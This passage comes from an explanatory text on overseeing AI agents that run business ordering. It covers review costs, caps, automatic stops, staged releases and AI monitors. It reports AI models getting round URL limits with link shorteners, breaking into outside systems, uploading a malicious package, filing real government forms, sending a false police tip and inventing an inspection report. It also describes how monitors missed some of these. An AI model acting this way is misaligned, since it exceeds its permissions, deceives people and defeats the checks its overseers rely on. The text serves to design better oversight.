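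The formula treats each order separately, but reviewers have limited attention. Suppose a firm places 1,000 routine orders and ten large ones a day, and that reviewing all of them, rather than only the large ones, lowers the catch rate from 60 to 40 percent. Checking the routine orders then prevents at most £400 of losses a day, but the lower catch rate adds £200 of expected losses on each large order, or £2,000 a day. The firm would lose less by reviewing only the large orders.

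### When the error rate is a guess

Firms rarely know how likely an agent is to make a mistake that could ruin them. Suppose an agent has placed 1,000 large orders without a ruinous one. A standard rule in statistics is that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is 0.3 percent. If a ruinous order would cost £5 million, reviewing each order could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to £9,000. The firm would need many more orders to narrow this range, and by then it will probably have switched to a newer model.

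Errors can also happen together. An error rate of 0.5 percent could mean that one order in 200 is wrong every day, or that every order is wrong on one day in 200. With 1,000 routine orders a day and a loss of £200 per wrong order, the average loss is £1,000 a day in both cases. But in the second case, the firm loses nothing for months and then £200,000 in one day, which could bankrupt a small firm.

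Clustered errors are easier to catch, though. If a reviewer checks ten orders early on the bad day and has a 60 percent chance of spotting each error, she will miss all ten only about once in 10,000 times. With scattered errors, ten checks a day would catch a mistake only about once a month. A small daily sample therefore works well against a fault that affects every order. The calculation assumes that missing one error doesn't make her more likely to miss the next. If the orders look right because the sales data are wrong, she will probably approve all ten.

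Irreversible losses are a different problem, because a bankrupt firm can't recover by saving money on reviewers later. For an action the firm couldn't undo or survive, such as deleting its only customer database, it makes more sense to require approval whatever the estimated error rate.

### Caps and automatic stops

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody knows the error rate. In the Beer Game experiments, one such cap cut the cost of the agents' worst run by 45 percent. But firms can easily design a cap badly. An agent limited to 100 cartons per order can still place 50 orders of 100 cartons, so the firm also needs a daily limit on the combined total for all its agents.

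A limit also doesn't prevent an action that nobody thought to include. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal work. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report, which The Pulse of NH quotes in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder.

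Agents may also find a way round a limit. Anthropic restricts the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will open, partly to block attacks. Several Claude models got past the restriction by using free link-shortening services, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. An agent with a £5,000 limit per order might similarly split a £9,000 order in two to finish its task.

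A stricter design lists what the agent may do, such as ordering 300 named products from 12 named suppliers, and has software reject everything else. This closes most of the gaps but removes much of the reason for using an agent. For example, Claudius could not have found Dutch chocolate milk for a customer under such a rule.

Automatic stops limit how long a fault can run. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second halt at the futures exchange was enough for prices to begin recovering. A firm could similarly have its software stop sending orders when the hour's total reaches five times the usual amount, and wait for a person to restart it.

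Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster kind of stop that the company built for its tests of AI models. A program looks for attempts to escape the test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A stop like this could have saved PocketOS's database.

False alarms are the main weakness of automatic stops. Suppose a real fault occurs once in 1,000 days and the stop always catches it, but the stop also goes off by mistake on one ordinary day in 100. About ten in every 11 stops will be false alarms, and staff may learn to press "restart" without investigating. A stop can also cause damage, as the shutdown of the British flight-planning program did.

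### Toyota's practice of stopping the line

The carmaker Toyota has long used machines that stop when they detect a fault and leave the repair to people. It calls this *jidoka*, sometimes translated as "automation with a human touch". The idea goes back to a loom that Sakichi Toyoda invented, which stopped by itself when a thread broke. Nobody had to watch each loom continuously, so one worker could look after several.

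Toyota's practice has four steps:

1. A machine or worker detects something abnormal.
2. The machine stops, or the worker stops the line.
3. Someone comes at once to fix the immediate problem.
4. The team finds the cause and changes the process so that the fault does not return.

The last step separates this from an ordinary emergency stop. Knight Capital mostly skipped it after its smaller trading error in 2011. Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who wrote about Toyota's methods, thought a factory could get 90 percent of the benefits of full automation this way, without machines that correct their own faults. The 90 percent figure is an old rule of thumb, not a measurement.

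Ordering software can often stop at little cost. Suppose the oat milk shop's program receives no sales data one evening and holds that night's order. On the day the delivery would have arrived, the shop has its 15 cartons of safety stock to meet demand for 20. About five customers go without, which costs $9.50 in lost profit, and the next order replenishes the stock. The owner has a day to find the broken data feed. A program that kept running might read the missing data as zero sales, or order for weeks from an old forecast.

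This works less well when nothing looks abnormal. A broken thread is easy to detect, but the order for 32 cartons that set off a bullwhip effect would have passed any sensible check. Stopping is also harder when other firms are waiting for the output or when nobody is available to restart the line.

Toyota's workers can stop the production line themselves, and AI agents need a reliable way to stop their own work. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made a security exercise impossible to solve and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times. Unable to stop, it also looked for other routes to its target and broke into an outside organisation's system, as Anthropic reported in September.

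### Releasing changes in stages

Many failures begin with a change to the software, so a firm can limit the damage by trying each change in a few places first. A retailer with 200 shops could test a new ordering program in two of them, compare the results with the other shops, and keep the old program ready. If a fault costs £1,000 a day per shop and takes three days to find, it would cost £6,000 in the two test shops, compared with £600,000 if every shop had switched at once.

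Three days is probably too short a trial for software that orders stock. If the supplier takes four weeks to deliver, an oversized order won't fill the stockroom until the following month, and by then the retailer may have released the program everywhere. The retailer would have to check the orders during the trial instead of waiting for deliveries. Faults that only rare inputs trigger are even harder to catch, and no trial of reasonable length would have revealed the one in the British flight-planning program.

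Going back to the old version, which programmers call a rollback, can't recall a delivery or unsend an email. It can also make things worse, as it did at Knight. A firm should therefore test that the old version still works before relying on it.

### Exceptions and drills

Software can also handle the ordinary decisions and pass unusual ones to a person. This fails if the software does not recognise which ones are unusual. GPT-5 mini, for example, was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. A safer rule is to refer decisions based on facts that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a new supplier or an order three times the usual size.

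Referrals also pile up when conditions change. Suppose a firm places 10,000 orders a day and its software refers 50 of them to a person, who needs about four hours to check them at five minutes each. If a sudden change in demand makes 2,000 orders look unusual, checking them would take one person about 21 working days. The firm has to decide beforehand what happens to a referred order that nobody reviews in time. The software could repeat last week's quantity for a milk order, but a contract with a new supplier should wait for review.

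An unanswered request can also disrupt an agent's later work. In one of Andon Labs' vending businesses in 2025, customers wanted refunds that only the staff could pay, and the staff did not respond for some time. Andon Labs reported that the chief executive agent began writing about a "payment apocalypse" and created many useless notes and tasks. The company found that such escalating language could make agents use their tools less efficiently, so a slow human reply may leave an agent less able to manage without help.

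If the whole system goes down, the firm needs a manual fallback that people have practised. A drill shows how much work they can do. Suppose one clerk can place 40 orders an hour by phone. Five clerks can place 1,600 in an eight-hour day, so a firm that normally places 10,000 a day should decide in advance which 1,600 matter most. Asahi had to make this kind of choice during a crisis, when it restarted its breweries with one beer.

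Drills should also cover when to call the software's manufacturer, since British air traffic control called too late. They are less useful for learning how staff would perform under stress, because a planned drill on a quiet day, with working phones and a printed list of products, is much easier than a cyberattack in December.

### Can AI oversee AI?

Andon Labs does not expect people to be a lasting safeguard. The company writes in its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*) that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". It plans to launch and expand businesses without humans in the loop and to rely on AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they misbehave. The company predicts on its recruitment page (also titled *Andon Labs*) that by 2027 safety protocols will be the only software that AI models need.

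The evidence on reviewers who tire or trust the software too much gives this view some support, as does the amount of material to review. In August 2025, with only seven vending machines, Andon Labs' staff could still read almost every conversation with customers but could not keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other. The company therefore had other AI agents read short, overlapping stretches of text and report clear misbehavior as it happened. A reasoning model also reviewed much longer stretches from time to time.

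Having monitors read short stretches saves money, but Andon Labs acknowledged that these monitors often could not tell whether a statement was true. When a founder asked one vending agent for the latest safety inspection report, the agent invented one, with a date, findings and a link. A monitor that saw only this exchange could easily have mistaken the reply for a helpful answer.

The company's staff also kept intervening. Some users copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only users' names, so it could not tell the fake profile from the real one. No order went out, because a person still had to approve each purchase. Andon Labs said it would keep people involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand such tricks.

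These positions are compatible if Andon Labs means that people can't supervise everything and that having them approve a few dangerous actions is a temporary measure. But the MacBook episode suggests that human review isn't always a mirage, because buying a laptop is a rare step for a vending machine and almost anyone would notice a price of $5.

#### Shared blind spots

An AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent it watches, as Project Vend's AI chief executive did. Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of orders wrong and the monitor misses one error in ten. If the monitor is equally likely to miss any kind of error, only 0.2 percent of orders go out wrong. But if half of the agent's errors come from a false assumption that the monitor shares, and it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, 1.1 percent of orders go out wrong. The monitor then catches 45 percent of errors instead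 of 90 percent.

That monitor could still be worth having. If a check costs a penny, it pays for itself on a routine £200 order, where catching 45 percent of errors saves an average of 45p. But a firm might trust the 90 percent figure and let the monitor approve £50,000 orders by itself. It would then lose an average of £550 an order rather than the £100 it expected.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor accepted an agent's mistake. In the security exercises where Opus 4.6 could not abort, the company told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In another of these exercises, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that the internet was real.

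Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated, but they caught the others. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. Separate filters used in Anthropic's products would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

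The company also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. The original's failure therefore came at least partly from the interpretation it had already built up, and a fresh copy of the same model could catch what it missed.

It is hard to decide how much information to give a monitor. Andon Labs' monitors had too little context to check facts, while one of Anthropic's was given the agent's explanation and accepted it. A firm could give a monitor the invoice, stock count and bank balance, but leave out the agent's reasons for the order. Using another company's model as the monitor might also help, but only if it makes different mistakes from the agent, which the firm would have to test with planted errors.

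### How long actions went unnoticed

Monitors can't help if nobody runs them. Anthropic kept transcripts of its models' work, but some of the actions in its October 2026 report went unnoticed for months. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives the State Department's dates for visa applications that a Claude model submitted to the department's live website, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates for the false murder tip.

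| Action | When it happened | When Anthropic told the agency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 visa applications | August 2025 | October 2026 | about 14 months |
| One more visa application | May 2026 | October 2026 | about 5 months |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 81 days |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The police had not noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. The State Department did not process any of the visa applications.

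Most of the actions in the report were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. One research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands. A business agent that can't get a supplier's order form to work could behave similarly.

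Members of Congress wrote in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. They added that the earliest security incident known at that stage had gone undetected for about three months. The AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts still missed a group of them, including those of the exercise that Opus 4.6 had tried to abort in January. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

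Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. People could not have done the whole search themselves, since reviewing the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person more than 75 working years. The wider search found all four known security incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude was again looking for mistakes by other versions of Claude.

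Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It also built software to block the kinds of action described in the report, and according to Search Engine Journal, the software stopped every reported case in tests. Since Anthropic built it with those cases in mind, the result is only weak evidence that it would stop a new workaround.

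The delays may overstate how long a serious mistake would stay hidden in a business. Anthropic looked for severe incidents first, and considers the real-world impact of these actions minimal. Many of them also began with unclear or impossible tasks. In a shop, an invoice or an angry customer would reveal many mistakes within weeks. But if an agent made one £200 mistake a day and nobody noticed for 72 days, as happened with the false tip, the firm would lose £14,400.

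A firm that can monitor only some of its agents' work should include the messages and forms they send out. If an agent makes a false statement on a form or wrongly promises something to a job applicant, no invoice follows, so the firm's accounts may never reveal the mistake.
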